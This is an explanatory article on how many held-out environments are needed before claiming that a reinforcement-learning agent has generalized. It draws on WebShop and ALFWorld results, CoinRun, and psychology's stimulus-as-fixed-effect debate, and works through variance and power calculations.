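# How many held-out environments are needed before claiming that an RL agent generalized

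## What it means for an RL agent to generalize, and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, observes the result, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that grades how well it did. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that it collects more reward. Researchers long used RL on video games and simulated robots, and many now use it to make language models better at browsing the web, looking things up or operating software.

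An agent generalizes when it also does well in environments it did not train in. How much testing that claim needs depends on what counts as a new environment, and papers define this quite differently.

### From a web shop to a household

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in a simulated web shop and then tested them in a simulated house.

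The shop and the house are both environments: worlds with their own rules, observations and actions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, describe the shop, which they stocked with about 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon. A task is one shopping request, for example black-and-blue sneakers that can handle rain, with soft soles, for under $90. The agent can do two things, type a search or click a button. Clicking "Buy" ends the episode (one attempt at one task, start to finish), and only then does the reward arrive:

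reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is right) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys a waterproof, soft-soled pair for $80 in the wrong colour meets three of the four requirements and earns a reward of 0.75. The type match lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product.

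During training, each model attempts every task eight times. The algorithm compares the eight rewards and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. A training run is one complete training from one random starting point, or "seed". A second run produces a somewhat different agent.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of a household simulator. The agent reads descriptions of rooms and issues commands such as "go to", "open", "heat" and "put". A typical task is to put a washed apple in the fridge. An invalid command gets the reply "Nothing happens."

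Xi and colleagues also tested the shop-trained agents in three other environments: SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (a text game about crafting Minecraft items) and BabyAI (a grid world). These are their scores before and after training in the shop:

| Tested in | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (training environment) | 15.3 | 87.9 | 28.6 | 86.5 |
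| ALFWorld | 13.2 | 23.1 | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| SearchQA | 23.7 | 25.8 | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 18.5 | 33.6 | 40.8 |
| BabyAI | 61.8 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 79.2 |

After training on shopping tasks, the 3B model's score on ALFWorld's household tasks rose by almost 10 points, while the larger model's fell by more than 2. Anyone who had tested only the 3B model, and only in ALFWorld, could have concluded that shopping practice carries over to household tasks.

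### Three tests under one name

The easiest test of generalization gives the agent new tasks in the environment where it trained. Yao and colleagues split 12,087 shopping requests from the same distribution into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. Agents can do very well on this kind of test. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7B model only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

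*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as an executable set of rules that fixes the available actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a check for success, all of which can change while the rules stay the same.

By that definition, ALFWorld's "unseen" test set is still the mildest kind of test. Its 134 tasks take place in rooms that do not appear in training, with different layouts and containers, but the commands, physics and feedback are the same. Shridhar and colleagues describe the set as measuring out-of-distribution generalization.

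A harder test moves the agent to new environments of a familiar kind. Yao and colleagues trained an agent in their simulated shop, then tested it on the real Amazon and eBay with 100 requests and no further training. It succeeded on 28.7% of requests in the simulator, 25% on Amazon and 21% on eBay. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of this test in *WebGym*. They trained an agent that works from screenshots of web pages and tested it on 1,167 tasks, each from a different website and none from a website used in training. Its success rate rose from 26.2% before training to 42.9% after.

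Researchers disagree about whether those 1,167 websites are separate environments or tasks within one environment, the browser. Zhang and colleagues generally count new web content with unchanged controls as new tasks rather than new environments, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) classifies a move from Amazon to eBay as "in-domain". The sensible count depends on the claim. The 1,167 websites are a large sample for the claim that an agent can handle unfamiliar websites, but closer to a sample of one for the claim that it can handle unfamiliar software.

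The hardest test changes the rules, observations and actions together, as in the move from shop to house. Xi and colleagues trained a separate agent in each of their five environments and tested each one in the other four. Scores in those other environments rose by an average of 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, compared with 15 to 79 points in the environment where the agent trained. Some transfers lowered scores sharply. The 7B model trained in BabyAI fell from 28.6 to 10.3 in the web shop. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and the web shop does not, and Xi and colleagues conclude that agents trained in BabyAI came to depend on the list.

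Papers often report these tests side by side or label one as another. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), for example, has a single "generalization" table that covers both new ALFWorld rooms and WebShop for agents trained in ALFWorld. Compared with standard RL, the proposed method raised success from 66.7% to 76.3% in the new rooms and from 5.7% to 10.8% in WebShop. Both agents in the WebShop comparison mostly failed, whereas the same method reached 68.6% in WebShop when the agent trained there.

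Other papers use the word even more broadly. *CrossEnv* (2026) tests new combinations of environments that the agent already knows. In *MemCo* (2026), several agents share a memory, and an environment counts as unseen if the agent under test gathered no experience there, even if other agents did and shared it. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines a generalizable agent as one that performs well across varied "instructions, tasks, environments, or domains", which would cover nearly all of the uses above.

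*LatentGym* (2026) shows that it is not hard to keep two tests of generalization separate. The first keeps the environment and changes only a hidden parameter inside it. The second trains the agent on three environments and tests it on a fourth, rotating which one is withheld. In the second test, the trained agent earned more total reward than the untrained model in all four held-out environments, by 14% on average. Strictly, a held-out environment is one that the researchers used neither for training nor for any choice about the agent, such as its settings or which saved version to keep.

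### A thousand tasks, one environment

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents on ALFWorld's unseen rooms over 128 episodes. Some games repeat, so the episodes cover 74 distinct games, all from one environment.

Which of the three numbers matters depends on the claim. For a claim about household tasks in ALFWorld, the relevant number is the 74 games, but for a claim about new environments it is one. It would still be one with a thousand games, because every ALFWorld task shares the same command list and the same unhelpful reply, "Nothing happens." An agent that handles this reply badly will do so in task after task, so the thousandth task would mostly repeat what the first few hundred showed.

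For example, the shop-trained 7B model lost 2.4 points in ALFWorld but gained 12.2 in BabyAI and 7.1 in TextCraft. Testing it on more of ALFWorld's household tasks would have measured the loss more precisely, but only testing in BabyAI and TextCraft could reveal the gains.

Testing on only a few environments limits what can be concluded, even when the result is extreme. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), every version of the model produced valid plans for 0% of 500 test problems from two planning domains absent from training. That leaves little doubt that the model failed to generalize to those two domains. But because the study covered only two domains and a single small model, the paper calls the result strong evidence of a gap in its setting "rather than a definitive statement".

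### How RL came to separate training from testing

For years, RL researchers did not hold out any tasks for testing. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave them a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, and Atari became a standard benchmark. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that Atari research evaluated agents on exactly the environment they had trained on. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing that environment.

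Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much memorizing went on. They were not the first to separate training levels from test levels, and they credit an earlier benchmark based on Sonic the Hedgehog, among others. But their game, CoinRun, made the measurement easy. It is a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without dying. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The authors trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, tested them on levels they had never met, and repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets. They did this with two neural networks, a small standard one and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved:

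| Training levels | Small network: training / test | Deeper network: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 84.0 | 98.1 / 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels and about two thirds of the unseen ones. The difference between the training and test scores is the generalization gap. It fell below one percentage point at 8,000 training levels for the deeper network, but was still 1.7 points at 16,000 for the small one. In a maze game from the same study, the deeper network, with a memory component added, needed about 64,000 training mazes to bring the gap below one point. The number of levels needed therefore varies with the network and the game, even among one laboratory's games.

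The gap can also mislead on its own. Part of the small network's improvement came from a ten-point drop in its training score, and Kirk and colleagues note that an agent acting at random in both settings has a gap of zero. It makes sense to read the gap alongside the test score.

CoinRun tests agents on new levels, not new environments. Every level has the same goal, controls and kinds of obstacle, and the training and test levels come from the same generator. The experiment measured how many levels of one game an agent must train on to handle other levels of that game. Cobbe and colleagues call the levels "training environments", so someone skimming the paper could wrongly conclude that an agent needs thousands of environments to generalize. The follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used a suite of games and recommended training on 500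 levels of each game and testing on other levels of the same game, so no game is held out.

### How far to trust a score

Any test score is partly luck. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, calls an evaluation an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of some underlying quantity. Four statistical terms describe this noise, and a made-up example can explain them. Suppose a model solves 50 of 200 household tasks (25%) before RL training and 60 of another 200 (30%) afterwards, a gain of 5 percentage points.

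The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 3.1 points for the first score and 3.2 for the second. The standard error of the gain is √(3.1² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about −4 to +14 points. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true gain. This interval is compatible with anything from a small loss to a large improvement.

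The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if training had changed nothing. Here it is about 0.26, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. It does not mean there is a 26% chance that training did nothing, though even people who have studied a lot of statistics make that mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread and persistent.

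Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If training adds 5 points, a study with 200 tasks per model will get a p-value under 0.05 only about 20% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% takes roughly 1,250 tasks per model, though usually fewer if both models get the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. Rerunning the same 200 tasks doesn't substitute for adding new ones, because repeated attempts at one task are correlated. *evalci* cites work in which standard errors that account for this correlation were more than three times as large as the naive ones.

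With 1,250 tasks, the made-up study would be a good one, but its confidence interval would still apply only to household tasks in one simulator. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and show that the two need different calculations. A claim about new environments covers a still wider universe, made up of environments. Before calculating a standard error, it therefore helps to identify what the claim generalizes over and how many of those things the researchers sampled.

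## Stating the claim and the environments it covers

After RL training in the web shop, Xi and colleagues' 7B model did slightly worse in ALFWorld and better in SearchQA, TextCraft and BabyAI. Whether these four results support the claim "training in a web shop improves the model in new environments" depends on what the claim means. The number of environments a study needs also depends on this, so the first step is to write the claim out in full.

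### Five claims

Most statements about generalization to new environments amount to one of five claims, which run here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | In full | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Named environments | The agent improved in these environments, listed by name | Enough tasks in each one to tell a gain from noise |
| Average | It improves on average over a stated population of environments | A set of environments that can stand for the population |
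| Most | It improves in more than half of the population | The same kind of set, plus a measurement of each gain precise enough to show whether it is above zero |
| Next environment | It will probably improve in the next environment someone takes from the population | A good estimate of how much the gain varies from one environment to another |
| Rare failure | It fails in almost none of the population | A large set of environments, a definition of failure and a deliberate search for failures |

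The named-environments claim covers only the environments tested. In statistical terms, it treats the environment as a fixed factor. The other four claims treat it as a random factor, meaning that the tested environments represent a wider population. The right treatment depends on the claim the researchers want to make, not on the scores. The same choice applies to training runs, since a claim about one saved agent treats the run as fixed and a claim about the training method treats it as random.

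An agent can improve on average while getting worse in most environments if its gain in one is large enough. The shop-trained model's average gain over the four environments was 4.75 points, but BabyAI supplied nearly two thirds of it, and without BabyAI the average drops to about 2.3. Counting the environments where the model improved avoids this problem, but noise can change the count when the differences are small. The model improved in three of the four, but with a few hundred tasks per environment, noise could easily account for the small gain in SearchQA or the small loss in ALFWorld, so the true count might be two or four.

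A company that wants to use an agent in its own software cares about that one environment, so an average over many others is only indirectly useful. It needs the next-environment claim, which makes sense only with a probability attached. If the agent improves in 90% of the population of environments, it has a 90% chance of improving in one picked at random. The shop-trained model's results ranged from a small loss to a gain of 12 points, so a loss in a fifth environment would not be surprising.

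To claim that failures are rare, researchers have to define a failure, for example as a drop of more than 5 points. By that definition, the shop-trained model had no failures in four environments. This is weak evidence, because an agent that fails in one of every five environments would often have no failures in four. The 7B model that Xi and colleagues trained in BabyAI did fail, losing 18 points in the web shop.

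### Clark's nouns and verbs

Psychologists ran into this problem in language experiments. Participants typically read, type or recall a few dozen words, and the researchers draw a conclusion about a whole class of words, such as nouns. In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark argued that the usual statistics did not justify this generalization, and named the mistake "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

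Clark explained it with a thought experiment from a paper by Coleman. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment in a form that works for any task with words, such as typing them quickly.

Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. Individual words still differ, because some are short and familiar and others are long and rare. Experimenter A believes people type nouns faster. She picks some nouns and verbs at random, and by luck her nouns are a little easier than her verbs. She gives the same words to all her participants. Most of them type the nouns faster, and her statistical test is significant.

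Experimenter B believes the opposite. He also picks nouns and verbs at random, but in his set the verbs happen to be easier. His participants type the verbs faster, and his result is significant too.

Both experimenters' conclusions are correct for the words they used but wrong for English as a whole. If either of them repeated the study with new participants and the same words, they would probably get the same result. Their tests show that other participants would produce the same difference on those words, but not whether other words would produce it. Recruiting more participants makes the problem worse, because each experimenter becomes more certain of a difference that came from the chance selection of words.

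Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used computer simulations to estimate how often this kind of analysis finds an effect that does not exist. They compared four tests. F1 allows for variation between participants but not between words, F2 does the reverse, and F′ and min F′ allow for both. In extreme cases, the false-positive rates of F1 and F2 were at least ten times the intended rate, or at least half of such experiments at the usual 5% cutoff.

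Forster and Dickinson found that the better tests, F′ and min F′, were very conservative when words differed little from one another, so they would miss real effects. Clark had recommended these tests, and for a time the *Journal of Memory and Language* treated min F′ as standard. Psycholinguists later settled into reporting F1 and F2 side by side, which Clark had not advised.

In an RL study, environments correspond to the words and tasks to the participants. If one laboratory tested the shop-trained 7B model only in ALFWorld and another tested it only in BabyAI, they would disagree as the two experimenters did, no matter how many tasks each used.

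### Yarkoni's generalizability crisis

*Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* describes how social psychologists also raised this worry during an earlier crisis of confidence in their field. One of them, Epstein, wrote that even a result that replicates is unlikely to hold if the stimuli change slightly.

Tal Yarkoni turned this into a general criticism of psychology in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). Psychologists usually state their hypotheses in words and test them with statistics. Yarkoni argues that the test is informative only if the words and the statistics refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Researchers routinely treat participants as a random factor, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalize over them, so their claims are broader than their statistics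 support.

Yarkoni's main example is verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognizing it. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported it in 1990. Their participants watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were less likely to pick the robder out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. In 2014, more than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment together and found the effect again.

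Every laboratory in this study showed the same video, so the results cover only one robber. The study was excellent evidence by ordinary standards, with many laboratories, a great many participants and a plan fixed in advance, but it established only that describing this robber makes people worse at recognizing the same robber. Another face might be easier to put into words, and describing it might do no harm or even help.

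Yarkoni reanalysed the data with an extra term for how much the effect varies from one video to another. That variation cannot be estimated from a single video, so Yarkoni tried a series of assumed values. The usual analysis implicitly sets the variation to zero, and at that value the effect was clearly different from zero. As the assumed variation grew, the interval around the effect widened until it included zero.

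A study with one held-out environment likewise cannot estimate how much the gain varies between environments, however many tasks or training runs it includes. Two or three environments give only a very poor estimate. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a brain-scanning study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely use similarly small and variable sets of stimuli. The number of stimuli, like the number of people, limits a study's power.

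### The same fallacy in claims about GPT-4

Ball and colleagues brought Clark's argument to language models in 2024. They gave GPT-4 a list made up of two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times the first word appeared. A program generated a new random list for every question, with 500 questions per condition. The researchers then made three changes that would hardly matter to a person. They swapped the fruit for "airedale" and "aspidistra", they made mangoes 70% of the list instead of 50%, and they moved the list from the end of the question to the beginning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

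| List length | Original | Different words | 70% mangoes | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |

For lists of 20, the usual formula gives the original score a margin of error of about 4 points either way, but rewording the question raised the score by 28 points. The formula accounts only for chance variation in which lists were sampled, and Ball and colleagues conclude that its margin is a lower bound on the real one.

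The column for 70% mangoes is close to a real-life version of Clark's thought experiment. Someone who tested only lists of 10, 15 or 20 items would conclude that GPT-4 does worse when one word dominates the list, while someone who tested only lists of 30 or 40 would conclude that it does better. Both differences are statistically significant.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Ball and colleagues were not trying to settle whether models can count. Their study also has the kind of limit they warn about, because two wordings are enough to show that wording matters but far too few to show how much scores vary across all reasonable wordings. Keller and colleagues apply the same point to benchmarks in general in their 2026 NIST report.

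### What the critics say

The psychologist Daniel Lakens, who reviewed Yarkoni's article for the journal, objected to its picture of how science works. In Lakens's view, researchers propose a general claim first and then try to break it, rather than collecting observations and generalizing from them. He wrote that "generalizability is not a goal in itself". For him, testing a claim in new settings is useful because it makes the test more severe, meaning more likely to expose the claim if it is false.

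Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, answered that this does not remove the need to think about populations. In a typical study, the reasoning is that if the theory is true, condition A should score higher than condition B; A did score higher, so the theory is true. This argument is invalid. Yarkoni compares it to arguing that if God loves us all, the sky should be blue; the sky is blue; therefore God loves us all, even though the sky could be blue for other reasons.

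To repair the argument, the researcher needs a different first premise, that A would be unlikely to score higher unless the theory were true. This may be reasonable, but someone has to defend it by asking what else could have produced the result and whether the p-value applies to the same population as the claim.

Higher scores in three held-out environments support the claim that an RL agent learned general skills only if the scores would be unlikely to rise in all three otherwise, which depends on the environments. Claims about RL agents often omit this condition and rest on an invalid inference, that the agent must have learned general skills because such skills would raise the scores and the scores rose. If the training environment and all three test environments list the valid actions at every step, as BabyAI does, the scores could rise because the agent got better at choosing from a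 list, and the gain could disappear in an environment without one.

Adding more environments of the same sort helps less than it seems to. Yarkoni considers a theory that makes six independent predictions about the direction of an effect. The chance of getting all six right by luck is only 1 in 64, but rival explanations often predict the same six directions, so the result may not favor the theory over them. Similarly, an agent could score higher in six out of six environments just by learning to write commands in the right format.

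Lakens's advice is still well suited to RL. Yarkoni's main doubt about severe tests is that they are hard to construct in much of psychology, where almost any result has several plausible explanations. RL researchers can change one feature of an environment and keep the rest fixed, which psychologists can rarely do with people. If an agent seems to depend on the list of valid actions, they can remove the list and rerun the test.

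A different commentary raised the problem that random-effects models assume a random sample of stimuli, while experimenters choose theirs. RL researchers also choose their environments, and may pick them because they are popular, easy to install or already used in a competing paper. But making a general claim while treating the environments as fixed amounts to assuming that the gain is the same everywhere. An interval that allows for variation between environments reflects the uncertainty better, though it cannot correct for a biased choice of environments.

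*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) goes further, arguing that generalization comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, no matter how many settings researchers observe. It adds that expecting the future to look like the past is especially risky in psychology, because people behave differently once they know more. Similar caution may apply to trained agents, since the same shop training helped the 3B model in ALFWorld but not the 7B model. Even a well-sampled result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

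### When nobody has a list of all environments

Clark's experimenters could have drawn their nouns from a dictionary, but there is no comparable list of environments, and researchers build new ones all the time. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that language materials have to be a sample because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. That is also a good reason to treat environments as a random factor, but it doesn't provide a way to sample them.

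A researcher who accepts Yarkoni's argument can narrow the claim to environments that can be listed. Nobody can list every environment an agent might meet, but a researcher can list every text-based environment with public code that meets certain conditions on a certain date, and then draw from that list at random. The narrower claim is less exciting, but it covers the same set of environments as the calculation.

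In Lakens's approach, the researcher looks for environments where the claim is most likely to fail, such as ones with unfamiliar commands, no list of valid actions or unhelpful error messages. This doesn't require a list of environments. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim that the agent improves everywhere. Passing the tests is also good evidence for the claim, provided they were hard. The approach can't estimate an average or a proportion, because the researcher picked the environments for being unusual. It best suits the rare-failure claim, used alongside a random sample that shows how often failures occur.

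An explanation can also support predictions about environments that weren't tested. In Xi and colleagues' account, the BabyAI-trained agent came to rely on the list of valid actions. If so, it should show losses in any environment without such a list. Researchers could test this by adding a list to the web shop and seeing whether the loss shrinks. If it does, they would have evidence about environments they never tested. They still wouldn't know the size of the agent's average gain, since the explanation covers only one cause of failure.

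These approaches mostly suit different claims. A claim that uses the words "on average", "in most environments" or "in the next environment" is about a population of environments, so it needs some argument that the tested environments represent that population.

### Writing the claim down

A workable procedure has three steps: name the population, say how someone could sample it, and publish the limits of the claim.

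Naming the population means giving conditions specific enough that another researcher would agree on which environments belong to it. "Unseen environments" and "diverse agentic tasks" are too vague. Useful conditions cover what the agent observes (text or screenshots), how it acts (typed commands or mouse clicks), how long an episode lasts and how the environment measures success. They should also define what counts as one environment, which is disputed for WebGym's websites.

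Describing how someone could sample environments from the population tests whether the population is clearly defined. If the only possible method is "choose some well-known ones", the definition is probably still too vague. A study may have good reasons to pick its environments by hand, but it should then say so and explain how they might differ from the rest of the population.

Psychology already has a format for stating the limits of a claim. In 2017, Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement, in which researchers describe the people, materials and procedures for which they expect the result to hold, and explain why. The statement takes only a paragraph, and other researchers can use it to judge which failed replications would count against the finding.

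Here is how this might work for a typical vague claim: "RL training in a web shop improves generalization to unseen environments." A precise version could read:

> RL training in WebShop raises Qwen2.5-7B's average score, compared with the same model before training, across text-only environments that accept typed commands, check success automatically and had public code on 1 January 2026. The study drew its test environments at random from a list of all environments that met these conditions, and repeated the training several times.

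This version is a claim about the average, so a loss in one environment would not refute it. It specifies the comparison, without which "improves" has no meaning. The date matters because the available environments keep changing. Repeating the training lets the claim cover the training method as well as one particular agent.

The statement of limits might then say:

> The result should hold for other environments that meet these conditions. The study offers no evidence about agents that work from screenshots, tasks that take hours, or models of other sizes. An average gain does not rule out large losses in individual environments.

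The study in this example is imaginary. The results from Xi and colleagues in four environments support only a claim about those four, listed by name.

An RL team that cannot name a population of environments can reasonably make no claim about environments in general. It can instead report the score in each environment by name, with a margin of error that covers the tasks in that environment. Yarkoni similarly tells psychologists that if they find it too hard to match their statistics to their words, they can drop the statistics and present a qualitative argument.

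## Why more seeds or tasks cannot replace more environments

Once a team has specified its population of environments, it can estimate the average gain more precisely by adding environments, training runs with new seeds, or tasks. Tasks are usually the easiest to add, because most environments come with hundreds of them, and more runs take only computer time. A new environment often takes the most work, since someone has to install it, connect the agent to it and check the scoring. But extra seeds and tasks can't make up for testing in only four environments, because they don't reduce one part of the error.

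### Four sources of error

Suppose a team trains S agents from different seeds, tests every agent in the same E environments on n tasks each, and averages all the gains. Four kinds of variation can make that average differ from the true average for the population.

- **Environments.** Training in a web shop may help a lot in BabyAI and hardly at all in SearchQA, so the average depends on which environments the team picked. The standard deviation of the true gain from one environment to another is tau.
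- **Training runs.** One seed may produce an agent that is better everywhere than the agent from another seed. The standard deviation of the true average gain from run to run is sigma_s.
- **Runs in particular environments.** Two agents can have the same average gain while one does better in ALFWorld and the other in BabyAI, perhaps because they picked up different habits in training. This is the run-by-environment interaction, with standard deviation sigma_es.
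- **Tasks.** An agent's gain differs from task to task within an environment, partly by luck. The standard deviation is sigma_e.

Averaging k independent errors divides their variance (the square of the standard deviation) by k. The team's average contains E environments, S runs, E·S pairings of a run with an environment, and E·S·n task results. Dividing each variance by its own count and adding them up gives:

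variance of the average gain = tau²/E + sigma_s²/S + sigma_es²/(E·S) + sigma_e²/(E·S·n)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. The term tau²/E contains neither S nor n, so it stays the same however many seeds or tasks the team adds. All the agents visit the same environments, so if those environments happen to suit shop-trained agents unusually well, averaging over thirty agents instead of three will not remove that advantage.

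### A worked example

This example uses tau = 6, sigma_s = 2, sigma_es = 3 and sigma_e = 45, all in percentage points. The values are made up but plausible. The four gains of Xi and colleagues' shop-trained 7B model have a standard deviation of about 6 points, though some of that is noise. The task-level value, sigma_e, is large because a pass-or-fail task scores either 0 or 100.

| Environments | Runs | Tasks per environment | tau²/E | Run term | Interaction term | Task term | Standard error |
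|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 3 | 100 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 3 | 25 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 100 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Going from 3 training runs to 30 takes ten times as much training and lowers the standard error only from 3.6 points to 3.1. With four environments, it can never fall below 3.0, the square root of 36/4. Going from 4 environments to 16 lowers the standard error from 3.6 to 2.0 with no extra training. Testing on 16 environments with 25 tasks each takes as many task attempts as testing on 4 environments with 100 tasks each, but the standard error is 2.3 instead of 3.6.

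Adding tasks helps when there are very few of them. With 10 tasks per environment instead of 100, the task term in the first row would be 16.9, nearly twice the environment term, and the standard error would be 5.3. But going from 100 tasks to 1,000 would lower the standard error by only 0.2 points.

The number of runs also sets a minimum standard error. With three runs, the run term stays at 1.3 however many environments the team adds, so the standard error cannot fall below about 1.2. In this example, a single run with 16 environments gives a smaller standard error than 30 runs with four environments. But the team cannot measure sigma_s from a single run, and that design could give the larger standard error if runs differed by much more than 2 points.

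The environment term, tau²/E, applies only when the claim is about a population of environments. For a claim about four named environments, it drops out, and with 30 runs the standard error is 0.6 points. The margin of error is then about 1.2 points either way for those four environments, but about 6 points for the population they came from. A paper that calculates its margin for the tested environments but makes a claim about the population makes the mistake that Clark and Yarkoni described in psychology.

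The formula slightly overstates the benefit of extra runs because it assumes that every run gets new tasks and a new measurement of the comparison model. In practice, all runs usually share the same tasks and one baseline score, so any chance error in those affects every run. Part of the task term therefore shrinks only with E·n, and extra seeds help even less than the table suggests.

### Power that levels off

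The same limit applies to psychology experiments in which people respond to words, faces or other stimuli. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) showed in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that when all participants see the same stimuli, power typically levels off below 100% as the number of participants grows. The maximum depends on the stimuli and can be low. Researchers had missed this because they usually calculated power as if stimuli added no random variation.

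*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) considers a study that compares two categories of stimuli, such as faces from two ethnic groups, and looks for a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). If the study uses 8 faces in total and the faces account for 30% of the variation in responses, the paper's formula gives it at most about a 20% chance of detecting the effect, however many participants it has. With 32 faces, the maximum rises to about 70%. If the faces account for only 10% of the variation, the maximum is a little under 50% with 8 faces and about 99% with 32.

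The worked example has a similar limit. Even with unlimited seeds and tasks, a study with four environments has at most about a 38% chance of detecting a true average gain of 5 points. The real chance is lower because the 38% is calculated as if tau were known, and the team would have to estimate tau from only four environments.

As a rule of thumb, Judd and colleagues recommend adding to whichever sample is smaller, unless the larger one varies much more. Adding 10 participants to 300 does little, while adding 10 stimuli to 10 may do a lot. Researchers often get the balance wrong. In one field the review mentions, the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli.

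The review also suggests giving different participants different stimuli when each can respond to only a few, because this yields more power than giving everyone the same ones. In the RL example, the team could test each of its three agents in a separate set of four environments, for a total of 12, without adding task attempts per agent. This would lower the standard error from 3.6 points to 2.6. The team would still have to install all 12 environments and measure the untrained model in each, and it could no longer separate the run-by-environment interaction from ordinary differences between environments.

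As with tasks, the trained agent and the comparison model should be tested in the same environments so that differences in difficulty cancel out. These differences do not cancel out when an agent's average is compared with a score from another paper that used other environments.

The same logic applies to replication. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original study. Retraining an agent with new seeds and testing it in the original four environments mostly shows that the result holds in those four.

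### Brain scans of 111 people looking at 20 faces

In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Jacob Westfall, Thomas Nichols and Tal Yarkoni measured how much difference this makes to real data by reanalysing brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. During the scans, 111 people looked at 20 faces (10 fearful and 10 angry) and 3 simple shapes. Hundreds of earlier studies had found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responds strongly to faces.

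The researchers analysed the data in two ways. The standard analysis allows for differences between people but assumes that a person's brain responds identically to every face in a category. The alternative also gives each face its own effect and estimates how much those effects vary. The table shows z-scores, which are each effect divided by its uncertainty. A z-score of about 2 corresponds to the usual 0.05 cutoff.

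| Comparison | Standard analysis | Allowing for variation between stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala, faces against shapes | z = 26 | z = 2.8 |
| Amygdala, angry against fearful faces | z = 3.3 | z = 0.7 |
| Regions out of 100 with z above 3, faces against shapes | 59 | 2 |
| Regions out of 100 with z above 3, angry against fearful faces | 27 | 0 |

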